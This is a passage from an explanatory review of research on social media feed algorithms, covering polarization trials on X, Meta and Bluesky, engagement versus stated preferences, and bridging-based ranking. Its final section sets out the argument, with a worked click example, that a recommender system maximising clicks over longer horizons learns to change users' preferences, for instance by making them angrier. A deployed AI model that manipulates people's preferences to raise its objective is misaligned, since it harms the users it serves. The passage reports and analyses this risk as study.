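Taking the algorithm away didn't reverse any shift to the right it had caused. Gauthier and colleagues explain this by looking at the accounts people followed.

Turning off a feed's algorithm stops new suggestions but doesn't undo the follows that came from earlier ones. Suppose a man follows 100 accounts, most of them about cycling, and reads their posts in a chronological feed. He turns on the algorithm, and it shows him posts by a conservative activist he has never heard of. He likes them and follows the activist. When he goes back to the chronological feed, he still sees the activist's posts, because that feed shows everyone he follows.

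The researchers found signs of this among the 2,387 participants who let them collect the names of the accounts they followed. Of those who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of the people assigned to the algorithm followed conservative accounts at the end of the experiment, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The increase in followed activist accounts came entirely from conservative activists. People who turned the algorithm off did not significantly change which accounts they followed.

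Gauthier and colleagues then checked how these choices affected the chronological feed by looking at what participants saw, or would have seen, on it at the end of the experiment. For people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, the chronological feed contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than it did for those who had not. There was no such difference before the experiment.

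This would also explain the result at Meta. People on Facebook and Instagram had used algorithmic feeds for years before the trial, and a chronological feed would still show them the friends, Pages and groups they had added in that time. Leaving a platform altogether removes those accounts from view, and experiments in which people did so have found some political effects. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 trial in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. In a larger trial in 2020, leaving Facebook reduced support for Trump, although that result fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

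The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The researchers randomised which feed people saw, but not whether they followed activists, so they can't tell how much of the change in opinion came from the new accounts. Lasting persuasion would produce the same asymmetry, since someone persuaded that the investigations into Trump were unfair may still believe it after the posts that convinced them are gone.

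Differences between the two groups may also contribute. For example, people who choose a chronological feed may care more about controlling what they read and may react differently when a feed changes. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other in age, education and similar traits, but reweighting cannot correct for unmeasured traits.

Chance is a less likely explanation. Far more people turned the algorithm off than on, so the estimate for turning it off is more precise. Its margin of error is roughly 0.05 standard deviations either way, which rules out a shift back of 0.12. A trial could avoid comparing two self-selected groups by randomly assigning new users to a feed when they joined and later turning the algorithm off for some of them.

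### Filter bubbles

Many people expect feeds to polarize users by enclosing them in filter bubbles. On this theory, the system infers a user's politics, shows more posts the user agrees with, and gradually shuts out everything else. The theory claims both that feeds narrow what people see and that this narrowing polarizes them.

Facebook's algorithm showed people more content from both their own political side and the opposing side, and less from sources in the middle. In the Meta trial, as Iyer reports, 53.7% of content in the algorithmic feed came from politically like-minded sources, compared with 48.1% in the chronological feed. The share from opposing sources was 20.7%, compared with 18.7%. This made the feed more partisan, but people still saw content from the other side. Only about a fifth of Facebook users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

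A companion analysis of 208 million American Facebook users compared the political news they could have seen, did see and reacted to. Liberal and conservative audiences grew further apart with each stage, and both the algorithm and the users' own choices contributed.

X's algorithm partly counteracted political bubbles. Gauthier and colleagues found that conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts shown to Democrats in the algorithmic feed, compared with 5.4% in the chronological one. However, the algorithm boosted activists on the user's own side more than those on the other side.

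The evidence is weaker for the claim that a narrower feed makes people more extreme. In another of the Meta trials, researchers cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for three months. They found no measurable effect on any of the eight measures of political attitudes they had chosen in advance, which included ideological extremity and affective polarization. But most of the replacement posts came from sources on neither side, so the trial was a weak test of what happens when people see more from their opponents.

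In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube and controlled what it recommended. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched for 23 minutes on average before they answered questions about their views. The result is good evidence against the idea that a few bad recommendations can radicalize an ordinary viewer, but it provides little evidence about the effects of watching every night for a year.

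Another study casts doubt on whether YouTube's recommendations lead people to extreme videos. In *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, the journalist Brown (2024) quotes Manoel Ribeiro, who co-wrote the study, as saying that people who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they do now. If so, viewers find much of the radical content they watch through other routes, such as searches, links or subscriptions.

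Some laboratory evidence does point towards bubbles. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which a ranking that combined personalization with a reward for engagement drew audiences apart and led people to read more ideologically extreme material. Such a change in what people read does not necessarily change what they believe.

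Conversation may change people's opinions more than reading does. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes experiments in which people's opinions grew more extreme, and their dislike of the other side increased, after they interacted with a like-minded group. Their dislike fell after they interacted with a mixed group. A feed that determines whom people argue with might therefore affect their opinions more than one that only selects what they read.

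### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching the whole algorithm did not change affective polarization in either the Meta trial or the X experiment. Both compared feeds that differed in dozens of ways, and the effects of some differences may have cancelled out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) left most of X's feed alone and moved only the posts they thought would do harm.

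The researchers chose eight attitudes to look for, including hatred of the other party, support for political violence or undemocratic practices, and opposition to working with the other side. A language model checked every political post and flagged those that expressed at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw. A browser extension then reordered each person's For You feed as it loaded.

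The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with a three-day baseline followed by seven days of reordered feeds. It consisted of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. One, with 727 people, tested moving hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. The other, with 529 people, tested adding hostile posts at random places in the feed, which raised exposure by 23%.

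People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers estimate that each change equals at least three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. The margins of error were wide, and the warming could be as small as 0.15 degrees or as large as 4. Still, two separate experiments produced opposite changes of about the same size, as one would expect if hostile posts were the cause. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their feed, so few could have been adjusting their answers to suit the researchers.

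Some of the effects wore off quickly. In surveys placed inside the feed, anger and sadness changed by about four or five points on a 100-point scale, but the survey after the experiment found no significant change in emotions. The researchers did not follow participants long enough to learn how long the change in warmth lasted.

Stray, Baker and colleagues ran a much longer test with 9,386 people in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026). For six months around the 2024 election, their browser extension altered feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. Each treated participant got one of five alternative rankings. One moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up, another also moved toxic posts down, and a third added stories from reputable news organisations. The other two replaced some political posts, one with posts that supporters of both parties should find valuable and the other with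 posts that defied political stereotypes.

Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they became cooler towards their own. Two rankings had significant effects by themselves: the one that combined constructive posts with fewer toxic ones and the one that added news. Support for partisan violence and empathy for the other side did not change significantly.

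An effect of 0.027 is less than a quarter of the shift in opinion that Gauthier and colleagues measured. Stray and colleagues note that it may understate what a platform could do, because their extension worked only on desktop computers and most people do most of their scrolling on phones. They also compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 in Piccardi's experiment, but their figure measures the gap in warmth towards two parties, while Piccardi's measures warmth towards one of them.

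### What users think other people feel

A feed might also change what people think others feel without changing their own feelings. *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (Northwestern University, 2026) describes a test of this by Northwestern's William Brady and colleagues on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 Democrats and Republicans each used one of three randomly assigned feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, as the large platforms do, and another showed them chronologically. The third, which the researchers called "diversified extremity", gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly.

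The engagement feed amplified political posts and moral outrage, especially after the election. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that in the period after the vote, users of the engagement feed saw 57.3% more political posts than users of the chronological feed.

In the experiment reported in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, published in *Nature*, participants rated from 0 to 100 how they thought their own political group felt about the opposing one, and the reverse (the question is in the paper's supplement). People on the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other side, and they overestimated the hostility. The feed did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared.

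According to Kellogg Insight, the researchers were surprised to find that people on the engagement feed underestimated how tolerant others were of toxic posts. Brady suggests that they saw angry replies alongside the toxic posts and concluded that the community disapproved. Northwestern University reports instead that people overestimated others' tolerance, but only Kellogg Insight's version fits the researchers' surprise.

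According to the supplement, 15.8% of posts from outside a user's network were toxic at the peak, compared with 10.0% of posts from inside it. Much of the amplification may therefore come from adding strangers' posts to a feed rather than from reordering friends' posts.

Bluesky's users lean left, and the study required participants to log in twice a day and to post or react at least three times a week. A casual user of a larger platform would probably see less of its feed.

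### Why the results differ

| Platform and year | Change to the feed | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Algorithm off | 3 months | No significant change in attitudes |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm off | 7 weeks | No significant change in attitudes |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm on | 7 weeks | Issue priorities and views on current events moved to the right |
| X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved down or up | 7 days | Affective polarization fell or rose |
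| Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Five alternative rankings | 6 months | Affective polarization fell slightly |
| Copy of YouTube, published 2025 | More partisan recommendations | 23 minutes on average | No detectable polarization |
| Bluesky, 2024 | Engagement ranking instead of chronological | 8 weeks | Users thought partisans more hostile |

The direction of the switch probably explains more of the difference in results than any other factor. The two halves of the 2023 experiment on X used the same platform and questionnaire, in the same season and for the same length of time. They differed only in the direction of the switch and in who switched. The Meta trial only turned the algorithm off, and its result agrees with that of the corresponding half of the X experiment. The two studies therefore do not contradict each other, although readers often treat them as if they did.

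Whether a study finds an effect also depends on which outcomes it measures. Turning on X's algorithm changed people's priorities and their views of the news but not their party identity. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* explains that opinions on current issues can shift quickly, while deeper political identities may take far longer than a few weeks to change. If Gauthier and colleagues had asked only about party identity and affective polarization, they would have reported another null result.

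Affective polarization can shift within days when a change to the feed targets it. Piccardi's team removed nine-tenths of the hostile posts from view, a far more concentrated change than swapping one whole feed for another. One week of this reordering shifted polarization, while three months of chronological feeds had not, so the length of the experiments alone does not explain their different results.

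The effects of platform and period are harder to judge, because nobody has run the same experiment on several platforms at the same time. X attracts people who want to read about politics, while Facebook showed most people little of it. The exceptionally heated election in late 2020 may also have left few people open to changing their minds. Gauthier and colleagues also point out that X's algorithm mostly pushed in one direction. An algorithm that amplified both sides equally could persuade just as many people without changing the average opinion.

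### What short trials can miss

A trial can detect only effects that are large enough to stand out from chance. If an algorithm shifted party identity by 0.01 standard deviations every seven weeks, no experiment described here would have detected it. Without any fading, those shifts would add up to about 0.74 standard deviations in ten years, a very large change. But opinions also drift back. If a tenth of the accumulated shift faded in each seven-week period, the total would level off at about 0.1 standard deviations (0.01 ÷ 0.1). A short trial cannot distinguish an effect that builds up for years from one that soon stops growing.

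Stray and colleagues think their six-month experiment was long enough, because companies find that users adjust to a change in ranking within about three months. But that finding is about how people use a platform, and political loyalties may take much longer to settle.

Random assignment also has a limit that a longer trial would not remove. It compares people who live in the same society. In the Meta trial, participants on chronological feeds still read what was shared by friends whose feeds were ranked. Suppose ranking had made all Americans six degrees colder towards the other party, one degree through each person's own feed and five through what their friends, newspapers and politicians said after reading theirs. A trial that changed only the participant's feed would detect only the one degree, because the other five would affect both groups equally.

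Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would work better if a whole platform adopted them, because less hostile people share fewer hostile posts and those who write for a large audience would have a reason to change what they write. This is reasonable, but their experiment could not test it. Effects can also shrink when everyone is exposed, for instance, if a wave of conservative posts provokes liberals to post more. Researchers could test this better by changing the feeds of whole towns or circles of friends and comparing them with groups whose feeds stayed the same, but they would need a platform's help to do it on a large scale.

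## The gap between what users engage with and what they want

A feed ranked by predicted engagement shows people what they will probably react to. That may not be what they want, depending on how wanting is defined, and researchers define it in at least three ways.

A revealed preference is a preference that an observer infers from a person's behaviour. For example, someone who opens ten videos about knife-making and none about tax reveals a preference for knife-making. Economists have traditionally trusted such evidence more than what people say, because a choice uses up time or money. But behaviour rarely shows a person's reasons. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop with experts from seven large platforms, gives the example of someone who likes a photo of a celebrity at the Grammys. The like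 could be for the awards, the artist or the dress. Behaviour also depends on which options were available.

A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked. It can include reasons and cover things the feed has never offered. But answers vary with the wording of the question, and people may choose answers that make them look good.

A reflective preference is what a person would want after informed, unhurried thought. Critics who say feeds fail their users usually have this in mind. Nobody can record it directly, because most people never do the thinking, and it is unclear how much thinking is enough, since a year of reflection might give a different answer than an hour.

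### From engagement to wanting

Few people defend engagement ranking with a formal argument, but it would need something like this one:

1. People choose which posts they engage with.
2. If people choose to engage with a post, they want to see more posts like it.
3. The more people want to see a post, the more they engage with it.
4. Therefore, the posts with the highest predicted engagement are the ones people most want to see.

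Each premise is often true. Someone who likes every photo of her sister's new baby does so by choice, wants to see more of them, and engages with them more than with posts she cares less about. But each premise also fails in familiar cases.

Viewing time is a poor measure of what people want when they scroll compulsively. Suppose a man opens a video app while the kettle boils and is still watching half an hour later. He chose to open the app, but each video started before he had decided whether to watch it. He chose the videos only in the sense that nobody forced him to stay, yet the system counts those thirty minutes as it would if he had planned them. An experiment in which people gave up money to keep a tool that limited their own use suggests that such sessions are common.

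Angry replies are a problem for the second premise. Suppose a nurse sees a post claiming that nurses are overpaid and spends five minutes writing a furious answer. She chose to write it and may be glad she did, but she didn't want ten more posts like the first. Some people enjoy a nightly argument and do want more such posts, but their replies look the same as hers. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018, in a passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote, that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them.

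The third premise fails for a dull but valued news report. A mother reads for 30 seconds about a change to school admissions and is glad to know about it, but neither likes nor replies to the post. With the weights X published in August 2026, the report scores 30 × 0.004 = 0.12 for her viewing time. A post insulting her football team might hold her for five seconds and have a 5% chance of drawing a reply, so it would score 5 × 0.004 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.27 and rank above the report.

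The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) also distinguished the news that tends to attract engagement from the news they thought an ideal feed should put first. They judged each feed as a whole, weighing trustworthiness against relevance and considering whether the mix of perspectives was balanced. A score calculated separately for each post can't represent a preference about the mix.

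A more careful defence of engagement ranking is based on whether users come back, rather than on their individual reactions. Users who dislike a feed can leave, and returning the next day is a more deliberate act than watching one more video. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms keep some users on a chronological feed for long periods, and that those users spend much less time on the platform and are less likely to keep using it. In the 2020 Meta trial, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

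This is better evidence than a count of replies, but people also come back out of habit or for fear of missing what their friends are planning. A chronological feed is also a weak baseline, so outperforming it doesn't show that engagement is the best thing to rank by, especially as the platforms' normal feeds also used other signals.

### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a user whose behaviour conflicts with their wishes. The paper introduces the model with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from this whether to refill the bowl, because the guest may love chips or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away.

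One feed can get more engagement than another and still be worse for the user. Suppose the probability that a user continues after each post is fixed at 0.8 in one feed and 0.95 in another. Sessions then average 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 posts in the first feed and 20 in the second. Suppose also that each post is worth +1 to the user in the first feed and −0.2 in the second, after subtracting the value of what else she could have done with the time. An average session is worth +5 in the first feed and −4 in the second, but a company that measures engagement by posts viewed will find four times as much of it in the second.

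Kleinberg and colleagues explain why anyone would keep going at −0.2 a post by dividing the user into an impulsive self and a deliberate self. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically continues to the next one. Otherwise, the deliberate self decides whether to continue.

In the model, *v* is the value of a post to the deliberate self while she is still interested, and *W* is the value of spending the same time elsewhere. The span *q* is the probability, after each post, that the deliberate self is still interested. The "moreishness" *p* is the probability that a post triggers the impulsive self.

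A session then has two phases. The deliberate self gets what she came for over an average of 1/(1 − q) posts, each with a net value of v − W. After that she would like to leave, but the impulsive self keeps her for another p/(1 − p) posts on average, each of which costs her W and gives her nothing. So:

average posts per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average value per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

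With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, making the posts more moreish has these effects:

| Moreishness | Posts per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (24 if she opened the app) | 0 (−9 if she opened the app) |

The last row differs because the user's deliberate self also decides whether to open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that this self knows what an average visit is worth, so the user stays away once that value falls below zero. The company sees engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero, as when a platform's heaviest user deletes her account.

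This assumption also limits when the −4 example can occur. A user who foresaw such a session would never start it, so it can recur only if she misjudges how her visits will go or arrives without deciding to, perhaps through a video embedded on another site.

The company in the model wants only to make its users happy, but it can't observe happiness, so it uses session length instead. Suppose a redesign doubles the average session in the first row from 5 posts to 10. If it does this by raising the span to 0.9, the session's value to the user doubles from 10 to 20, but if it does it by raising moreishness to about 0.83, the value halves to 5. The company can't tell which happened from session lengths alone. A charity that ranked posts by engagement would face the same problem, so removing advertising wouldn't be enough to solve it.

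In the model, the feed that maximises engagement is close to the best one for the user if no posts are very moreish and all are worth about the same. Some moreish posts are also more enjoyable, so a little moreishness can come with a gain in value. But engagement can mislead even when users have no impulsive self, if the material lasts longer but is worth less per item. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. The report on school admissions has the opposite problem, because the reader leaves once she has learned what she needs, so engagement understates its value.

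According to the model, a company could look for clues in whether people rate their long sessions more highly than their short ones, whether sessions are getting longer while fewer people open the app, and whether users leave as soon as they see a reminder to take a break.

Kleinberg and colleagues' account is theoretical, and they don't fit it to data from any platform. They treat users as unchanging, so they leave out habits. They also assume that the deliberate self's preferences are the ones that count. That is reasonable for someone who can't put down her phone at two in the morning, but a person who plans to read only about economic policy and keeps enjoying funny videos may have a poor plan.

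### Asking Twitter users about their own feeds

Comparing an algorithmic feed with a chronological one isn't enough to measure the gap on a real platform. If the algorithm picks angrier posts, users may prefer the angrier posts from the accounts they follow. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) therefore asked users about their preferences.

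In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten newest from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it, how it made them feel, and, if it was political, how it changed their view of each side.

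Overall, people preferred the algorithm's choices by only 0.06 standard deviations, even though the algorithm greatly increased the time people spent on Twitter. But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. If ratings followed a bell curve, the first difference would move a tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, and the second would move it down to about the 43rd.

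The political tweets the algorithm selected were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. They left both left-leaning and right-leaning users feeling worse about the opposing side, but only right-leaning users felt significantly better about their own. These are reactions to single tweets, so they are compatible with the longer trials in which switching to a chronological feed did not change affective polarization.

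The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they judged about twenty tweets one by one, which is unlike scrolling. The study also tested the algorithm at only one point in time, and X has since replaced it. But the main result is hard to explain if engagement simply measures what people want, because the same ranking that kept users on the platform for longer selected political posts that they were less likely to say they wanted.

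### Comparing X's feed with its users' values

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used a broader kind of stated preference. They asked 715 American X users about 19 basic values from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as caring, tradition and personal security. In September and October 2024, a browser extension collected each person's For You and Following feeds, and a language model labelled the values the posts expressed.

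To avoid the usual problem that For You also adds strangers' posts, the researchers looked only at posts from accounts the participants followed and identified which of them the algorithm promoted into For You. They then compared each person's ranking of the 19 values with the ranking in the posts, using a correlation that runs from +1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

The accounts people followed fitted their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts did not, with a correlation of −0.15. The algorithm favoured posts about security, tradition and following rules, and held back posts about caring, dependability and concern for everyone.

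To find out why, the researchers recorded what participants did in the 24 hours after their feeds were collected.

| Posts compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted by the algorithm | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Promoted by the algorithm, in a repeat of the study | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Liked by the user | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Reposted by the user | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Replied to by the user | −0.07 | +0.06 |

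People's likes and reposts matched their values, but their replies barely did. Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies therefore drive the feedback loop, especially for Democrats, in which people who object to a post are shown more posts like it.

The evidence for this loop is weaker than some reports of the study imply. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the likes and reposts in the table show the opposite. Even the Democrats' replies were almost unrelated to their values. The analysis covered 961 reactions from 149 people, and 6.8% of the reactions, or about 65, were replies. The researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

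Popularity could explain much of the pattern without any feedback loop. Across the platform, posts that attracted many reactions fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats', so an algorithm that favoured popular posts would suit Democrats less, regardless of which posts they replied to.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in a post quoted by 404 Media that the prediction of replies had been the largest source of "ragebait". Bier said that strengthening that prediction for friends' posts in July 2026 had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. X has not published the measurements behind that figure.

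People may also hold a value without wanting posts about it. Someone who rates caring highest might use X only for cricket scores. Milli's question about individual tweets is closer to what people want from a feed than the values in Epstein's study, which are closer to what they want from life.

### Surveys as a ranking signal

The simplest remedy is to ask users about posts and use their answers in the ranking. Platforms ask a small random sample of users questions such as "Is this post worth your time?", then train a model to predict how everyone else would answer and add that prediction to the weighted sum. Five of the seven platforms in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop already did this.

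Surveying a random sample of users has an advantage over measuring engagement, because the minority who produce most engagement and the organised groups that can manufacture it can't choose to be surveyed. But survey answers are much harder to predict than clicks. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation.

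Weak predictions can still help when a system applies them to enough posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook's ranking of political posts also used predictions of whether users would call a post "worth your time," and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

Survey answers depend heavily on wording. People answer "Do you like this post?" differently from "Is this post good for the world?", and on five-point scales most choose 4 or 5. YouTube addressed this clustering with options ranging from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also influence the answers through its choice of question. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. A survey chosen this way may be more useful for justifying a decision the company has already made than for learning what users want.

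Ranking for quality can reduce engagement at first and increase it later. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook ran the reverse test by removing some quality signals for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. Both tests used quality scores rather than surveys, but they point to a general problem with the one- or two-week tests that companies typically run, which can detect the early loss but end before the gain appears.

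Several platforms also told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, though Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this. Changes to ranking usually move broader measures, such as well-being, by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

### Ranking by stated preference or by values

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based entirely on what people said they wanted. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. The tweets in this feed expressed more happiness, less anger, less partisanship and less hostility between the parties than those chosen by Twitter's algorithm.

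Almost all the political improvement came from showing readers less from the other side. The simulated feed contained fewer tweets from their opponents and fewer attacks on their own party, but about as many attacks on the opposing party as before. Its effect on how readers felt about the two sides was not significantly better. A feed built this way could become an echo chamber, where people mostly see opinions they already hold.

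The pool held only twenty tweets, and an algorithm that favoured conflict had picked half of them. Readers might have welcomed polite posts from their opponents if there had been any. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other party, the simulated feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. But the researchers chose that rule without any participant having asked for it.

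The risk may also depend on the group. Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference increased people's exposure to their own political party, but they cite research on Facebook in which it reduced exposure to people's own race or religion. People seem to favour their own party partly by considered choice, so asking them to think won't remove that preference.

Another approach lets people choose the values behind their feed. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built sliders for the 19 Schwartz values. A user who turns "caring" up and "dominance" down gets a feed reordered to match. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the reordered feeds fitted users' values and differed substantially from the engagement-based ones. Users recognised the feed that matched a setting 72.6% of the time when the setting used one value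 and 61.5% when it combined several.

These experiments show that the sliders work, but not that people would be happier with such a feed after a month. Few people on large platforms use the controls they already have. Epstein, who worked on both the sliders and the study of X, told 404 Media that feeds in which everything matched a person's values would be "a very scary and dark reality". Epstein also guessed that many people value a varied feed, but admitted having no data on this.

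### Ranking for approval across divides

Bridging-based ranking is meant to avoid echo chambers by favouring posts that people on opposing sides approve of. Suppose 40% of Democrats who see post A like it but only 2% of Republicans do, while 15% of viewers from each party like post B. If equal numbers from each party see both posts, 21% of viewers like A and 15% like B, so a ranking by likes puts A first. One simple bridging rule multiplies the two parties' rates. A scores 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.008 and B scores 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, so B comes first.

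Cunningham and colleagues describe an internal Facebook study from 2020, which found that comments with politically diverse support tended to be much higher quality than those supported by only one side. Twitter used the same idea for Community Notes, the corrections that users write for misleading posts. Its researchers found that notes with diverse support scored higher for helpfulness and correcting false information.

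It is less certain that bridging improves a whole feed. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the six-month experiment, five alternative rankings slightly reduced polarization, and Stray and colleagues concluded that reducing polarization need not sacrifice engagement. But only two of the rankings had a significant effect on their own, and the one that added posts both parties should find valuable was not among them. Also, only 5,294 of the 17,095 people who installed the browser extension still had it on 10 January 2025, so the engagement results come from people willing to keep it.

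Bridging ranks a post by whether two groups both approve of it, which may not reflect what the individual reader wants. A well-founded complaint from a small minority could score badly because most people don't care about it, and the report on school admissions would rank no higher than before if neither group reacted to it.

### Do people say what they really want?

One objection to these remedies is that people answering surveys describe the tastes they would like to have. They say they want serious documentaries, then watch short comedy clips. If so, a feed built on their answers would show them things they don't actually choose to watch, and they might stop using it.

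The objection that people give answers that make them look good is strongest against broad questions about values, since anyone can easily say they value caring. It explains less of what participants in Milli's study said about particular tweets. People trying to look fair-minded would have rejected tweets attacking the other party, but the feed built from participants' answers included about as many of these as the feed chosen by Twitter's algorithm.

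What people do, like what they say in surveys, can be meant to make them look good. In Epstein's study, reposts matched people's stated values best, but reposts are public, so people can use them to show followers what kind of person they are. Private viewing is less likely to be for show, but it is also where people act most on impulse. The long-run results from YouTube and Facebook are useful because they don't depend on anyone's answers. Over months, people used a feed more when the company had removed some of what they clicked on.

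Quick surveys and sliders don't measure reflective preference, because someone who answers a pop-up while scrolling has hardly thought about it. Even when a person's answers and behaviour agree, they can be a poor guide to that preference. In their 2022 review of human values in recommender systems, Stray and colleagues consider a user who asks for dieting videos on a platform that could infer that she has an eating disorder. They ask whether the platform may refuse her, or is even obliged to, if there is evidence that such videos harm people with her condition. She watches the videos and says she wants them, so a company that refused would be relying on its own guess about what she would want if she were well.

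## When a feed changes the preferences it is meant to serve

Users' preferences change over time, and a feed can help change them. Surveys, value sliders and the model of a user with two selves all treat preferences as fixed. When a feed changes a user's preferences, the instruction "give users what they want" becomes ambiguous, because it doesn't specify whether to serve the preferences she had before the change or the ones she has afterwards.

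*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with Bob, whose feed can either show him conspiracy theories or leave them out. Bob currently never wants to see them, but if the feed showed them anyway, he would become a believer and want to see them all the time. Either feed would therefore leave him satisfied, and he would rate either one highly in a survey. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no way of choosing posts is best by every set of preferences the user might come to have.

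What someone clicks on can change without her preferences changing. Suppose a woman starts watching videos about bread. The recommender system may have found an interest she already had. She may have learned that she can save money by making her own bread. Or she may have come to love baking. Only the last is clearly a new preference, but all three can look the same in a record of clicks.

Some preferences also matter more than others. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values such as security. A feed that makes someone crave bread videos changes her less than one that alters her view of who deserves help.

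### The incentive to change users

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in his book *Human Compatible* that a recommender system can learn to change people because changed people are easier to serve. *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. Companies train the system to get as many clicks as possible.
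2. The system gets more clicks from people whose clicks are easier to predict.
3. Some posts make people easier to predict, for instance by making their politics more extreme.
4. Therefore, a system that learns well enough will learn to show people those posts.

An incentive, in this argument, is a matter of arithmetic. It exists whenever changing the user would raise the number that training maximises.

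Suppose a user has a 0.6 chance of clicking a gardening clip and a 0.5 chance of clicking an angry clip. Seeing the angry clip today would raise the user's chance of clicking it tomorrow to 0.9. Otherwise, the highest chance of a click available tomorrow is 0.6.

| Clip shown today | Chance of a click today | Best chance tomorrow | Expected clicks over two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
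| Angry | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

A system that maximizes clicks one day at a time shows her gardening on both days, because she is more likely to click on it (0.6) than on the angry clip (0.5). The expected total is 1.2 clicks. A system that maximizes clicks over both days shows the angry clip twice, because seeing it on the first day raises her chance of clicking on it the next day to 0.9, which brings the expected total to 1.4. The engineers asked only for clicks over two days, and her new taste for anger is a side effect of the plan that produces the most.

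This example shows that the argument depends on the system's horizon, the length of time over which it counts results. Russell writes about systems that maximise the chance of a click on the items shown, but a system trained only for the next click would not give up 0.1 of a click today for more clicks tomorrow. If a click tomorrow is worth *d* times a click today, showing the angry clip is better for the system when 0.5 + 0.9*d* is greater than 0.6 + 0.6*d*, which means *d* must be more than a third.

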